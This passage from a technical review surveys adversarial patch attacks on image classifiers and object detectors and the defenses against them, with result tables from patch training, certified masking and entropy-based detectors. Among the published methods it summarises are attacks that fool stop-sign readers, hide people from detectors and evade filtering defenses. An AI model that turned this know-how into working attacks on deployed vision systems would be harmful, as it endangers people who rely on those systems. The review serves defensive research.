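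| Attack | Undefended | Whole-image adversarial training | Defense against Occlusion Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on stop signs | 25% | 43% | 91% |
| Patch on 10% of a face image | 41% | 34% | 98% |
| Patch on 20% of a face image | 10% | 24% | 81% |
| Patch on 25% of a face image | 6% | 19% | 24% |
| Patch on 10% of a sign image | 59% | 70% | 88% |
| Patch on 20% of a sign image | 33% | 51% | 72% |

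These results show that the defense also works against other shapes and against patches somewhat larger than the training rectangle. Wu and colleagues also reported success against hearts and triangles. But the content of every test patch came from the same kind of process as the training patches. The eyeglass attack started from a plain color and the sticker attack from random noise, and both then adjusted each pixel separately by its gradient. The square patches were pixel-optimized too. A classifier would pass all these tests if it discounted any covered region or if it recognized pixel-optimized noise.

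A side experiment offers evidence on whether patch training lowers sensitivity everywhere. With faint noise of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel over the whole image, the undefended face classifier was right 2 percent of the time and the patch-trained ones 0 to 3 percent, so training had evidently not made the face classifiers less sensitive to small changes in general. It may have done so for the sign classifiers, whose accuracy against the same noise rose from 62 percent to between 77 and 80 percent.

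### Why an adapting attack should remove a shortcut

The main argument against a lasting texture shortcut starts from a model that has one partway through training, and it has three premises:

- Some harmful patches lack the texture that the model relies on.
- The attack finds such patches, because it optimizes against the current model.
- Training on them removes the weakness without bringing back an earlier one.

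If all three hold, every texture that the model comes to rely on stops working soon afterwards. In the end, the model can only keep a rule that works whatever the patch looks like. (That rule need not be occlusion invariance, since lower sensitivity everywhere might also be enough.)

There is good evidence that harmful patches do not need fine detail. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, attacked classifiers for 64-by-64-pixel images with patches covering 14 percent of the image. Unfiltered patches lowered an undefended classifier's accuracy from 55 to 3 percent. When they filtered high frequencies out of the patch throughout the attack, accuracy still fell to 7 percent.

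This assumes that the attack finds these patches, which it may not. Suppose that Model B from the nine-region example fades regions out gradually as their texture score rises, so the gradient leads toward patches with less texture, and that each attack step lowers the score by 0.03. A patch that starts as noise, with a score of 0.9, needs 14 steps to get below 0.5. A five-step attack stops at 0.75, so Model B never trains on a patch that would expose its shortcut. A patch that starts as a photograph with a score of 0.3 exposes the shortcut immediately.

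### Short attacks that start from noise

Metzen and colleagues trained one classifier in nearly this way. For every training image, the attack filled a patch with new random noise and optimized it for five steps against the current classifier. In a test with 2,500-step attacks, the trained classifier was right only 6 percent of the time against the strongest universal patches, compared with 2 percent for the undefended classifier. So recomputing patches for the current model helps little if each attack is too short to produce a strong patch.

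Running more attack steps takes more compute and does not always help. When Wu and colleagues trained sign classifiers with the 10-by-5 rectangle, accuracy against stickers was 71 percent after training with 7-step attacks, 85 percent with 20 steps and 74 percent with 50.

Meta adversarial training, the method that Metzen and colleagues propose, saves the attacker's progress instead. It keeps a collection of 1,000 patches, which start out as shrunken training images. Each has its own fixed step size and a target class, the wrong answer that it should produce. For every training image, the method

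1. draws five patches from the collection and picks the one that causes the highest loss;
2. improves it for five gradient steps against the current classifier;
3. trains the classifier on the image with the improved patch;
4. moves the stored patch a quarter of the way toward the improved one.

For example, if a stored pixel is 0.40 and the five steps raise it to 0.60, the stored value becomes 0.45. Over many rounds, the stored patches become strong without any long attack. Because their target classes differ, the patches are also less likely to all exploit the same weakness.

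Metzen and colleagues then repeated the training, changing only the starting point of the patch collection from images to random noise. They attacked each trained classifier with patches that started as noise, patches that started as images, and patches with the high frequencies filtered out. The table also includes universal adversarial training, an older method that keeps a single patch, starts it from noise and updates it one step at a time.

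| Training | No patch | Noise start | Image start | Low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| Universal adversarial training | 49% | 41% | 9% | 15% |
| Meta adversarial training, noise start | 58% | 56% | 32% | 26% |
| Meta adversarial training, image start | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% |

The last rows are close to a controlled test, because the two classifiers had the same number of training patches and attack steps, and both kinds of patch adapted throughout training. The classifier trained on patches that began as noise lost 2 points to new patches that began as noise, 26 to those that began as images and 32 to low-frequency patches. Adapting the patches during training did not remove this weakness, but starting them from images largely did. The second classifier lost only 6 points to low-frequency patches, although its training did not use the filter.

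The result does not quite prove a texture shortcut. Every low-frequency patch is also a possible unconstrained patch, so a perfect unconstrained attack would do at least as much harm as a low-frequency one. Against the noise-trained classifier, the attack from noise left accuracy at 56 percent and the low-frequency attack lowered it to 26 percent, so the attack from noise had missed harmful patches. Metzen and colleagues note that filtering can make the search easier. The noise-trained classifier may therefore also be vulnerable to some noisy patches that the attack could not find when it started from noise.

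They found a similar pattern in a traffic-light detector, YOLOv3. Their patches covered less than half a percent of the image and never overlapped a real traffic light, so a detector could ignore them without losing any information about the lights. The patches reduced the undefended detector's average precision from 41 to 9 percent. These figures are not comparable with AP50 because a predicted box needed only 10 percent overlap with the true box to count as correct. A detector trained with universal adversarial training scored 40 percent when the attack started from noise but 26 percent against low-frequency patches. A detector given meta adversarial training, with ten stored patches that started from noise, scored 39 and 35 percent on the same two attacks. Starting the training patches from image crops instead raised the low-frequency score to 39 percent.

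In the trained detectors, the damage came mainly from false detections of traffic lights on or near the patch. Low-frequency patches did not make any of the detectors miss many real lights. These results are for appearing attacks and may not hold for hiding attacks such as the dog shirt.

### Models that weaken the attack

A model under training can also reduce its loss by making the attack fail. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this for faint noise over the whole image. The paper studied a classifier trained against a one-step attack, which computes the gradient once and then changes every pixel by the full permitted amount. This classifier misclassified 27 percent of images when the noise was made for it, and 36 percent when the noise was made for a different, undefended classifier. The first attack should have been stronger because it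 had full access to the classifier, but training had made the loss curve so sharply around each image that the gradient no longer pointed toward harmful noise.

This is a serious problem for an attacker who adapts to the model. The training loss falls just as it would if the model had become robust, and the attack stops producing the patches that would correct the model.

Universal adversarial training may be a case of this with patches. Its classifier was 41 percent accurate against gradient attacks that started from noise, but 27 percent accurate against a random search that Metzen and colleagues ran without gradients. When an attack without gradients succeeds more often than gradient attacks, that is one of the warning signs of obstructed gradients, unless the random search had an easier task, such as fitting a separate patch to each image. The classifier with full meta adversarial training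 does not show this sign, since it was 57 percent accurate against the random search and 53 percent against the strongest gradient attack.

A model trained against weak attacks can also become vulnerable again to patches found earlier in training. Metzen and colleagues tested for this by running attacks throughout training and starting later attacks from the best earlier patches. With only one attack step per training image, meta adversarial training produced a classifier that scored 55 percent against attacks that started from noise but 46 percent against attacks that started from earlier patches. With five steps and the other standard settings, the scores were 56 and 55 percent.

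Tramèr and colleagues proposed augmenting the training data with noise made to fool other, fixed models. The model being trained cannot weaken those examples, but they also don't adapt to it, which is a serious drawback for patches.

### Generators and fixed patch banks

Vax-a-Net, the method of Gittings and colleagues, makes patches with a generator network. The generator takes random numbers and one of ten target classes, and produces a patch that looks like an abstract, brightly colored version of that class. During training, the patch is pasted anywhere in the image with a random rotation, covering 1 to 25 percent of the area. The generator first trains for 500 rounds against a frozen classifier, and then the two take turns training. To keep the classifier from avoiding the ten target classes, the loss also includes real pictures of them with their correct labels.

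The classifier never trains on the output of the two attacks used to test it. One is the pixel-by-pixel method of Brown and colleagues, and the other passes the patch through a neural network that keeps it closer to natural images. When patches covered 10 percent of the image and targeted the trained classifier, the three networks tested had accuracies of 41, 51 and 61 percent against the pixel-by-pixel attack, and 42, 54 and 55 percent against the neural-network attack. Undefended networks scored between 2 and 9 percent.

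The similar scores suggest that the defense does not depend much on how the generator draws its patches. Gittings and colleagues conclude that their networks learned real robustness rather than just learning to ignore a specific group of patches. But the test patches targeted the same ten classes as the training patches, so both sets may have had similar colors and shapes. A patch designed to look unfamiliar would be a harder test.

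The networks also misclassified 39 to 59 percent of the patched images, even though they had quickly learned to resist the generator's own patches. The generator had probably stopped finding the most harmful patches. Tramèr and colleagues warned of this risk with learned generators, since training continues on weak examples if the classifier becomes too strong for the generator.

Gittings and colleagues' printed-patch test provides less evidence about adaptation because it used the same patch against both networks. The patch was apparently made for the undefended network and transferred to the trained one. They photographed this patch, which was for the class "potpie", 126 times on or near everyday objects. The undefended network gave the attacker's answer in 84 photographs and the correct answer in 9, while the trained network gave the attacker's answer in 5 and the correct answer in 71.

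Incremental Patch Generation, by Lee and colleagues, builds a patch bank before training begins. The attack starts from random noise and optimizes a patch on a small random sample of images. It saves the result, draws a new sample and continues from the saved patch. This produced 25 patches in 113 hours, whereas the usual method took 49 hours to produce one. The patches also caused a wider spread of internal activity in the detector than patches made the usual way, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a sign that they cover more of the detector's weaknesses.

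But every patch in the bank targets the original, undefended detector, and none of them changes while the detector trains, so the argument that relies on an adapting attack does not apply. A new attack made the trained detector miss nearly as many objects as the undefended one did, so the variety of patches in the bank did little to make up for the lack of adaptation.

| Method | What the model trains on | Do the patches adapt? | Result on new patches |
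|---|---|---|---|
| Defense against Occlusion Attacks (Wu and colleagues) | Rectangles filled by gradient ascent, apparently from gray | Yes, new for every image | 98% accuracy on faces with 10% covered, but only pixel-optimized content tested |
| Meta adversarial training (Metzen and colleagues) | 1,000 stored patches that began as images | Yes, a few steps at a time | 53% accuracy on low-frequency patches, 59% without a patch |
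| Vax-a-Net (Gittings and colleagues) | A generator's colorful versions of ten classes | Yes, as the generator learns | 41–61% accuracy on pixel-by-pixel patches, 42–55% on more natural ones |
| Incremental Patch Generation (Lee and colleagues) | 50 patches that began as noise | No | 59% of objects missed, 62% before training |

The tasks and patch sizes differ between rows, so the numbers can't be used to rank the methods. None of these tests used patches constrained to look like an ordinary picture. The low-frequency patches in the second row come closest to a deliberate change of appearance.

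### Label leaking

A model may learn to recognize patches in order to discount them, but it can also exploit the way an attack works to get the right answer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, discovered this with faint noise over the whole image and named it label leaking. Their classifier, trained against a one-step attack, was right on 77 percent of clean images and 89 percent of attacked ones, even though an attack should never make images easier to classify.

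Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the attack's use of the correct label to compute its loss. The attack raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount, depending on the sign of the gradient for that label. The noise therefore depends on the label in a simple, predictable way that the classifier can learn to recognize. When they used a one-step attack that aims for an unlikely class and does not need the correct label, the classifier scored 77 percent on clean images and 73 percent on attacked ones. The effect also disappeared with many-step attacks, presumably because their noise is more varied.

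Removing the leak did not make the classifier robust. Against a many-step attack of the same strength, the classifier trained without the correct label was right 3 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for an undefended classifier.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports that attacked images became easier to classify than clean ones even when the attack did not use the correct label. Another explanation, which requires no hidden trace, is that after one-step training a small move in the attack's direction could lower the loss. The attack would then help the classifier, which is an extreme form of the weakened attacks that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

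Patches can leak information through their content, as whole-image noise does, and also through their position. Bayer and colleagues' detectors, for example, seem to have learned that patches appear on people. Li and colleagues' method, PBCAT, includes a precaution against leakage.

A simple check for a leak is whether the model is more accurate with patches than without them. The published results for Defense against Occlusion Attacks, meta adversarial training and Vax-a-Net show no obvious leak by this measure, because accuracy is lower with patches than on clean images.

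Incremental Patch Generation reports the trained detector's average precision, averaged over overlap thresholds from 50 to 95 percent, as 47 percent on clean images, 76 percent with the training patches and about 75 percent with patches of random noise. If these figures come from comparable images, the general robustness that Lee and colleagues infer cannot fully explain them, because covering part of an object should not make it easier to find. It is more likely that the detector learned to treat noisy squares as a sign of an object.

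## Random, blank and real-world occluders

Training on ordinary occluders, such as squares of noise, blank rectangles or pictures of other objects, takes much less computation than patch adversarial training because it doesn't require running an attack. However, it mostly fails to protect standard networks against adversarial patches, which suggests that the patches don't do their damage mainly by hiding part of the scene.

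### Training on random noise

Rao and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained the same small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and on German traffic signs. Their patches measured 8 by 8 pixels on images of 32 by 32, and never covered the central 10 by 10 pixels. They trained one classifier on patches of random pixel values at random positions, and others on patches optimized for 25 steps, either at a random position or at a position that the attack also optimized. In the second case, the attack tried moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right after every step, and chose the move that raised the loss most.

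The table gives each classifier's error on clean images and its robust test error against patches with optimized content and position.

| Training patches | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 100% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Random values | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Optimized content, random position | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
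| Optimized content and position | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

The random patches were the same size as the optimized ones and stayed in the same border area. On CIFAR-10, training on them gave practically no protection. None of the training raised the error on clean images.

On traffic signs, the random patches did help somewhat, probably because they appeared in many places. A sign classifier trained on optimized patches in one fixed position had an error of 93.9 percent against the same attack, compared with 79.9 percent for one trained on random patches. Varying the position evidently helped more than optimizing the content in a single place, but doing both was far better than either.

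Lee and colleagues got a similar result with an object detector. To make a second version of YOLOv5 more robust to common occlusions, they made extra changes to its training images, such as replacing some of the content with noise. Patches optimized against this version made it miss 59.3 percent of objects, compared with 60.0 percent for the version without the extra changes.

Guo, Stutz and Schiele, in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, are more optimistic about noise. A vision transformer divides its input into small squares, and they altered 10 percent of the squares in one example image in different ways. The transformer's confidence in the right class fell from 63.8 percent to 17.3 percent when noise replaced the squares, and to 3.1 percent when a five-step attack altered them. They therefore use noise as a substitute for optimized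 content because it takes less computation, and train on the squares where it disturbs the network most. This raised accuracy on a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 92.4 to 94.1 percent. But those images have corruptions such as blur and noise, not adversarial patches, and the results of Rao and colleagues give reason to doubt that the gain would carry over to patches.

Random patches are also a poor test of robustness. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) measured the accuracy of 127 classifiers with patches covering about 5 percent of each image. When the patches were random, a classifier's accuracy was close to a linear function of its accuracy on clean images, so the test provided little new information. The relationship was looser for patches optimized against three other classifiers.

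### More steps, more errors

Rao and colleagues also varied the attack length on CIFAR-10, this time with patches at random positions. The figures below are robust test errors. The attacker made three attempts per image, except in the last column.

| Training patches | 10 steps | 25 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 100 steps, 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
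| Random values | 54.7% | 76.1% | 93.8% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| Optimized for 25 steps, random position | 16.4% | 16.7% | 18.1% | 57.2% | 33.0% |

Training on random values protected against very short attacks, but the protection was almost gone by 100 steps. Every attack starts from random values, so a patch may still look much like the training noise after 10 steps.

The classifier trained on 25-step patches withstood longer attacks, but its error also rose steeply between 100 and 1,000 steps. It may have learned what lightly optimized patches look like, and these probably keep some of their starting noise. A longer attack would then produce a patch that looks too different for the classifier to discount. But the classifier may also have become less sensitive to patches in general, like Model C in the nine-region example. An attacker would then need more steps to do the same damage, whatever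 the patch looked like.

The last two columns slightly favor weak robustness. They compare three attempts of 1,000 steps with 30 attempts of 100 steps, both of which total 3,000 steps per image. The 30 short attempts raised the error from 18.1 to 33.0 percent. Short attacks could therefore find harmful patches, and a classifier that reliably recognized the look of such patches should have withstood them. The long attempts did much more damage, as both explanations predict.

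Doubling the length of the training attack from 25 to 50 steps also cut the error against patches at random positions from 60.9 to 30.6 percent, in the full test with 33 attempts of up to 1,000 steps. A 50-step patch presumably looks more like a 25-step patch than like a 1,000-step one, so the stronger attack seems a likelier explanation for the improvement than a wider range of patch appearances. On traffic signs, though, the longer attack did not help (the error went from 11.3 to 12.8 percent). Comparing how the short-run and long-run patches look would give better evidence, but Rao and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

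### Blank masks and certified defenses

Some defenses cover parts of the image themselves, and need a classifier that can cope with the gaps. *PatchCleanser* (2021) uses this idea to build a certified defense, meaning one that can prove for a given image that no patch up to a certain size will change the answer. It works with any classifier:

1. Prepare a set of blank masks, for example 36 in a 6-by-6 grid, such that at least one of them completely covers the patch wherever it is. If the patch is 5 pixels wide and the masks are 5 pixels apart, each mask must be 5 + 5 - 1 = 9 pixels wide.
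2. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, output that answer.
3. If they don't, take each masked image whose answer differs from the majority and add every mask in the set to it as a second mask. If the answer never changes, output it.
4. If no minority answer passes this test, output the majority answer.

*PatchCleanser* proves that this procedure is always right if the classifier gives the correct answer on the clean image under every pair of masks. At least one mask removes the patch and gives the correct answer, so the answers in step 2 can't all agree on a wrong one. A wrong answer can't pass step 3 either, because one of the second masks removes the patch. If the correct answer is in the minority, it passes step 3 when the first mask has removed the patch, because any second mask then leaves a clean image with two masked areas.

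The whole procedure is therefore occlusion invariant in the strict sense on every image it certifies. The classifier inside it only has to tolerate lost information, because the masks delete the attacker's content.

Classifiers learn this tolerance by training on images with blank masks. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) replaced randomly placed masks with the most harmful ones they could find. They tried every mask, kept the one that caused the highest loss, and then searched for the worst second mask in the same way. This search resembles the first step of Defense against Occlusion Attacks, except that the rectangles stay blank. With a set of 36 masks, the search takes 71 runs of the classifier per image, compared with 666 for trying every pair. A faster version that first narrows the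 search with larger masks takes 26 runs.

The faster version raised a vision transformer's share of certified images on ImageNet from 58.1 to 62.3 percent, with patches covering 3 percent of the image. In a test with another network and nine larger masks, the share was 45.1 percent after training on random masks, 46.9 percent with masks over the regions that Grad-CAM highlighted as most important, and 51.2 percent with the worst-case search.

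This kind of training has little effect on accuracy on ordinary images. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) compared classifiers trained with and without occluded images on three datasets and found that their accuracy on uncovered images differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. *RADAP* (2023) extends the training to face recognition. It uses masks of many shapes, since real patches need not be rectangular, and a separate network that finds patches so the system can remove them.

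None of this shows whether a classifier trained on blanks resists patches when nothing removes them. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) report relevant figures in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. With normal training, a single mask over the center of a sign caused errors on 50 to 59 percent of images, because speed-limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits. They therefore trained two networks on signs with pairs of blank masks, often near the center. The share of images that *PatchCleanser* could certify rose from 1.7 to 53.5 percent for the smaller network and from 4.8 to 60.0 percent for the larger one.

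They also attacked each classifier with patches covering 2.4 percent of the image, optimized for 100 steps without the masking procedure in place.

| Network | Training | Accuracy, no patch | Accuracy, patch | Accuracy, patch, with double masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Normal | 97.9% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small | Blank masks | 97.3% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 99.2% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
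| ResNet-50 | Blank masks | 97.9% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

Without double masking, training on blanks made one network about 6 points less accurate against patches and the other about 4 points more accurate. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once, so differences of this size could be chance. Both networks clearly became far better at recognizing partly hidden signs, but this did not consistently improve their accuracy against patches.

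### Choosing only the color and position

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks that place plain rectangles on an image. Some choose only the rectangles' position and size, while others also choose their color. A second network learns by trial and error where to put the rectangles, without using the classifier's gradients. It is rewarded for lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct class and penalized for covering more of the image.

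These rectangles were effective at causing errors, but not at causing a particular wrong answer. Yang and colleagues explain that a plain patch can only remove information. This is not quite true of color, since the attack worked better when it could choose the color than when every rectangle was gray. A blank card can still do a lot of damage if an attacker chooses the worst place for it, and most blank-patch baselines understate this damage because they report an average over random positions.

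Yang and colleagues then gave the attack ready-made textures, 30 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They made these by collecting texture statistics from photographs of each class and generating images with the same statistics. The attack selects a texture, a square crop of it and a position in the image, but doesn't adjust any pixels to the image or classifier under attack. It succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. The patches covered about 3 percent of the image when the goal was to cause any error, and under 10 percent on average when the goal was a specific wrong class.

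An attack with an ordinary sticker would be even more restricted, because its content would not come from texture statistics for a target class. Horiba and colleagues found that a picture of a robot gripper did more harm than their optimized patch, which suggests that unmodified pictures can sometimes be enough. They tested robot-control models without patch training, so the result doesn't indicate how a patch-trained model would respond.

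### Compositional networks

Robustness to occlusion can also come from a network's design. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Out of the Box*, studied compositional networks, which recognize an object as an arrangement of parts. For each location in the image, the network has a description of what each class should look like there and a general description of things that are not the object, and it uses whichever fits better. The general description is the same for all classes, so a patch that resembles no part of any class adds the same amount to every class's score and can't change the answer. A patch that resembles part of the wrong class might still change it.

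One study compared a compositional network with an ordinary network and with one trained against patches using Rao and colleagues' code. Neither attack used gradients. One was Yang and colleagues' texture attack, and the other used random search to optimize a patch pixel by pixel. The table gives the attack success rate on object photographs that were correctly classified before the attack, with patches covering up to 10 percent of the image in total.

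| Network | One texture patch | Four texture patches | Eight texture patches | One pixel-optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 95.4% | 94.1% | 99.6% |
| Patch-trained | 34.2% | 79.5% | 95.7% | 75.4% |
| Compositional | 7.8% | 24.9% | 49.2% | 18.0% |

The compositional network was much more robust than the patch-trained one, even though it was never trained on patches. In one example, it even treated pictures of wheels pasted onto a photograph of a vehicle as occluders. This is the best evidence that handling ordinary occlusion well can protect against adversarial patches, but the protection comes from the network's special design rather than from training on occluders. An attack with access to gradients could also search for content that the network mistakes for part of another class.

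The compositional network is less accurate where small details matter. On traffic signs without any attack, it was right only 61.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.2 percent for the ordinary network, because it confused similar speed limits. After it was trained further and combined with an ordinary network, accuracy reached 93.0 percent, but the texture attack's success rate rose from 23.7 to 64.4 percent.

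Training the network on pixel-optimized patches reduced the success rate of a single texture patch from 91.6 to 34.2 percent, but that of the pixel-optimized patch only from 99.6 to 75.4 percent. If the network had learned a simple texture shortcut, training should have helped it more against the pixel-optimized patch than against textures.

However, the pixel attack was more flexible because it could fit its patch to the trained network over 10,000 steps, while the texture attack was limited to a fixed collection. The textures also began as random noise, so they may share some fine detail with the training patches. On traffic signs, where patches covered 1 percent of the image, training helped only slightly against either attack (from 90.1 to 79.9 percent for textures and from 92.6 to 79.4 percent for pixel-optimized patches).

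Splitting the same area into several patches removed most of the benefit of training. With eight texture patches, the patch-trained network did no better than the ordinary one. It evidently had not learned to ignore whatever covers a tenth of the image. It may have learned to expect a single patch, a shortcut based on the number or size of patches instead of their texture.

### Pictures of other objects

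Real occluders usually have their own shapes and textures. Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023), in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, trained networks on images in which squares from a second image replaced some of the original squares. Each image's label mixed the two classes in proportion to their areas. The networks were ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and Swin, a vision transformer.

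They also made two sets of test images with more realistic occlusion. In one, cut-out pictures of objects such as drones, skateboards and popcorn cover 10 to 30 percent of each ImageNet photograph. The other has real photographs of more than 40 household objects, partly hidden behind red or blue blocks of wood or pieces of cardboard.

| Network | Cut-out objects, original | Cut-out objects, Patch Mixing | Real blocks, original | Real blocks, Patch Mixing |
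|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 47.6% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 49.4% | 50.1% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| Swin, tiny | 56.5% | 57.2% | 41.9% | 40.2% |
| Swin, small | 60.4% | 60.2% | 44.3% | 48.2% |

ConvNeXt trained with Patch Mixing matched the original Swin when the test images contained squares from other images, as in training. On more realistic occluders, Patch Mixing improved ConvNeXt by at most about 2 points. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the occluder hides the object, but Swin did much better than ConvNeXt on the same cut-out objects, so ConvNeXt still had room to improve. Even without an attacker, learning to ignore one kind of occluder may not help much with another.

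Lee, Bargal and colleagues did not test Patch Mixing against optimized patches. They found that transformers are naturally good at ignoring unrelated content, but this does not guarantee robustness, since Lovisotto and colleagues reduced some transformers' accuracy to zero with patches that drew the network's attention.

### Testing patch-trained models on benign occluders

If patch training taught a model to cope with occlusion in general, the model should also do better with gray squares, bags and sunglasses. The best figures for gray squares come from Bayer and colleagues (2026), who put squares in eleven shades of gray on half of the people in their test images. Each square was half as wide as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. The squares lowered the undefended YOLOv10 detector's average precision from 59 to 52 percent.

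In one series of experiments, each new detector trained on a single patch optimized against the previous detector. After five rounds, average precision with gray squares was still 52 percent. In another series, detectors also trained on the patches from all earlier rounds and scored 54 percent. This small gain may be chance, because the scores already differed by 2 points in the first round, when both series had only one patch to train on and used the same training procedure.

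Patch training did little to help the detector find people behind a blank square. That alone doesn't rule out occlusion invariance, but the patches' content still mattered. Across all patches and detectors in the first series, optimized patches lowered detection scores by an average of 10 points more than gray squares did.

Lee and colleagues, who developed Incremental Patch Generation, tested their patch-trained detector on squares of random noise. It missed 17.8 percent of objects, compared with 52.5 percent before patch training. But this detector probably learned to treat noisy squares as a sign of an object, so the improvement is weak evidence that it handles occlusion better.

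Tests with everyday occluders seem to be missing. Two arXiv searches for patch-trained models on benign or natural occluders found only these two studies. One search included the terms sunglasses and masks, but neither included leaves, stickers or datasets of occluded objects, so they may have missed relevant tests.

It is also unclear whether patch training can do harm, for instance by making a detector miss a person in a finely patterned coat. The cut-out objects and real blocks from Lee, Bargal and colleagues would be a convenient place to start, since researchers could test a patch-trained ImageNet classifier and an ordinary one on the same occluders.

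## Smooth and low-frequency patches

Smooth optimized patches are a stronger test of patch training than benign occluders. They can do nearly as much harm as unconstrained patches, but they lack the fine detail that a texture shortcut would probably depend on.

### Where the fine detail comes from

Projected gradient ascent adjusts each pixel of a patch separately. If two neighboring pixels start at 0.5 and their gradients have opposite signs, ten steps of 0.03 take one pixel to 0.8 and the other to 0.2, and nothing in the attack makes them similar again. A patch that starts as random noise has such differences from the beginning, and steps that move neighbors in the same direction don't remove them.

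In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) optimized five patches to hide people from Faster R-CNN and compared them with 16 pieces of ordinary photographs. They used a wavelet transform, which sorts the contrast in an image by scale. The first level compares neighboring pixels, the second compares neighboring blocks two pixels wide, and the block width doubles at each further level. The patches had much more contrast than the photographs at each of the first five levels, up to blocks 16 pixels wide, and about the same amount at the sixth.

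The excess contrast therefore extends beyond the finest grain, so a patch without that grain could still look unusual to a model. The scale also depends on the patch's distance from the camera. As a person carrying a patch walks away from the camera, the pattern covers fewer pixels and moves to finer levels, so a detector relying on this cue would need to recognize it at several scales.

### Two defenses that search for busy regions

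Some defenses use this tendency to find patches before the image reaches the model. Local gradient smoothing, which Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) introduced in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, works as follows. (The gradient here is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, not the gradient of the model's loss.)

1. Compute the size of the brightness gradient at every pixel.
2. Rescale these values so that the smallest in the image is 0 and the largest is 1. Call the result g.
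3. Divide the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, and select those in which g averages more than 0.1.
4. Multiply every pixel in the selected blocks by 1 - 2.3g, or by 0 if that number is negative.

A pixel with a value of 0.8 and a g of 0.3 becomes 0.8 * 0.31, or about 0.25. Any pixel with a g above about 0.43 turns black. This scaling raised an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 11 to 71 percent when patches covered 2 percent of the image, but lowered it from 76 to 71 percent on clean images.

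A smooth patch can stay below the threshold. An even fade from black to white over 42 pixels, the width of those patches, changes by about 0.024 per pixel. If the sharpest edge in the image goes from black to white in a single step, g is about 0.024 across the patch and the defense does not alter it.

Naseer and colleagues tested an adapted attack that skipped the smoothing step when computing the loss gradient. It succeeded on 18 percent of images, compared with 88 percent without the defense. But *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) reports that an attacker can easily break the defense by optimizing the patch with the smoothing step in place, so the 18 percent success rate was probably low because the attack was weak.

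Jedi, the defense that Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) describe in *Jedi*, measures entropy instead. For a small window of the image, the entropy in bits is

H = - sum over v of p(v) * log2 p(v)

where p(v) is the share of pixels in the window with the value v. Jedi slides the window across the image and flags places where H exceeds

threshold = mean + (w1 + w2) * standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from the entropy of clean images. The weight w1 sets how cautious the defense is, and w2 adjusts the threshold to each image, since a street scene has higher entropy than a clear sky. A small neural network then completes the outline of the flagged region, and Jedi fills the region in from its surroundings. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy under attack from 39 to 64 percent.

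Entropy does not measure smoothness, because it ignores where the pixels are. The four-pixel rows used earlier to explain total variation illustrate the difference:

| Row of four pixels | Total variation | Contrast within pairs | Contrast between pairs | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard: 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Gradual ramp: 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 bits |
| Two blocks: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |

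The ramp is much smoother than the checkerboard but has twice the entropy because it contains four different values.

This matters for interpreting one of Jedi's main results. When Tarchoun and colleagues ran an ordinary attack from a plain starting image, the patch's entropy quickly rose above that of most photographs and came close to that of random noise. When they limited the entropy during the attack, the patches partly evaded Jedi, but their success rate fell from 64 to 8 percent. Tarchoun and colleagues suggest that adversarial patches may inherently need high entropy. But their method lowered entropy by replacing some of the patch's colors with similar ones already in it. This reduces the number of colors without making the patch smoother, so the result does not show that smooth patches are weak.

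An attacker can also evade a frequency check without giving up fine detail. In *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022) blacked out large rectangles that had strong high-frequency content in images from a driving simulator. An adapted attack made the patch gray and split it into four with a white cross. Average precision against the adapted attack was 18 percent with the frequency check alone, compared with 19 percent for an undefended detector under the ordinary attack. Adding two checks for unusual colors raised it to 38 percent.

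### Three ways to make a patch smooth

Many attackers smooth their patches for a practical reason that has nothing to do with evading defenses. Cameras do not reliably capture sharp differences between neighboring pixels, as *DAP* (2023) points out. The usual remedy is a total variation penalty. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), the attacker minimizes

a * TV(u) + attack loss

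where TV(u) is the patch's total variation and the weight a determines how much smoothness counts.

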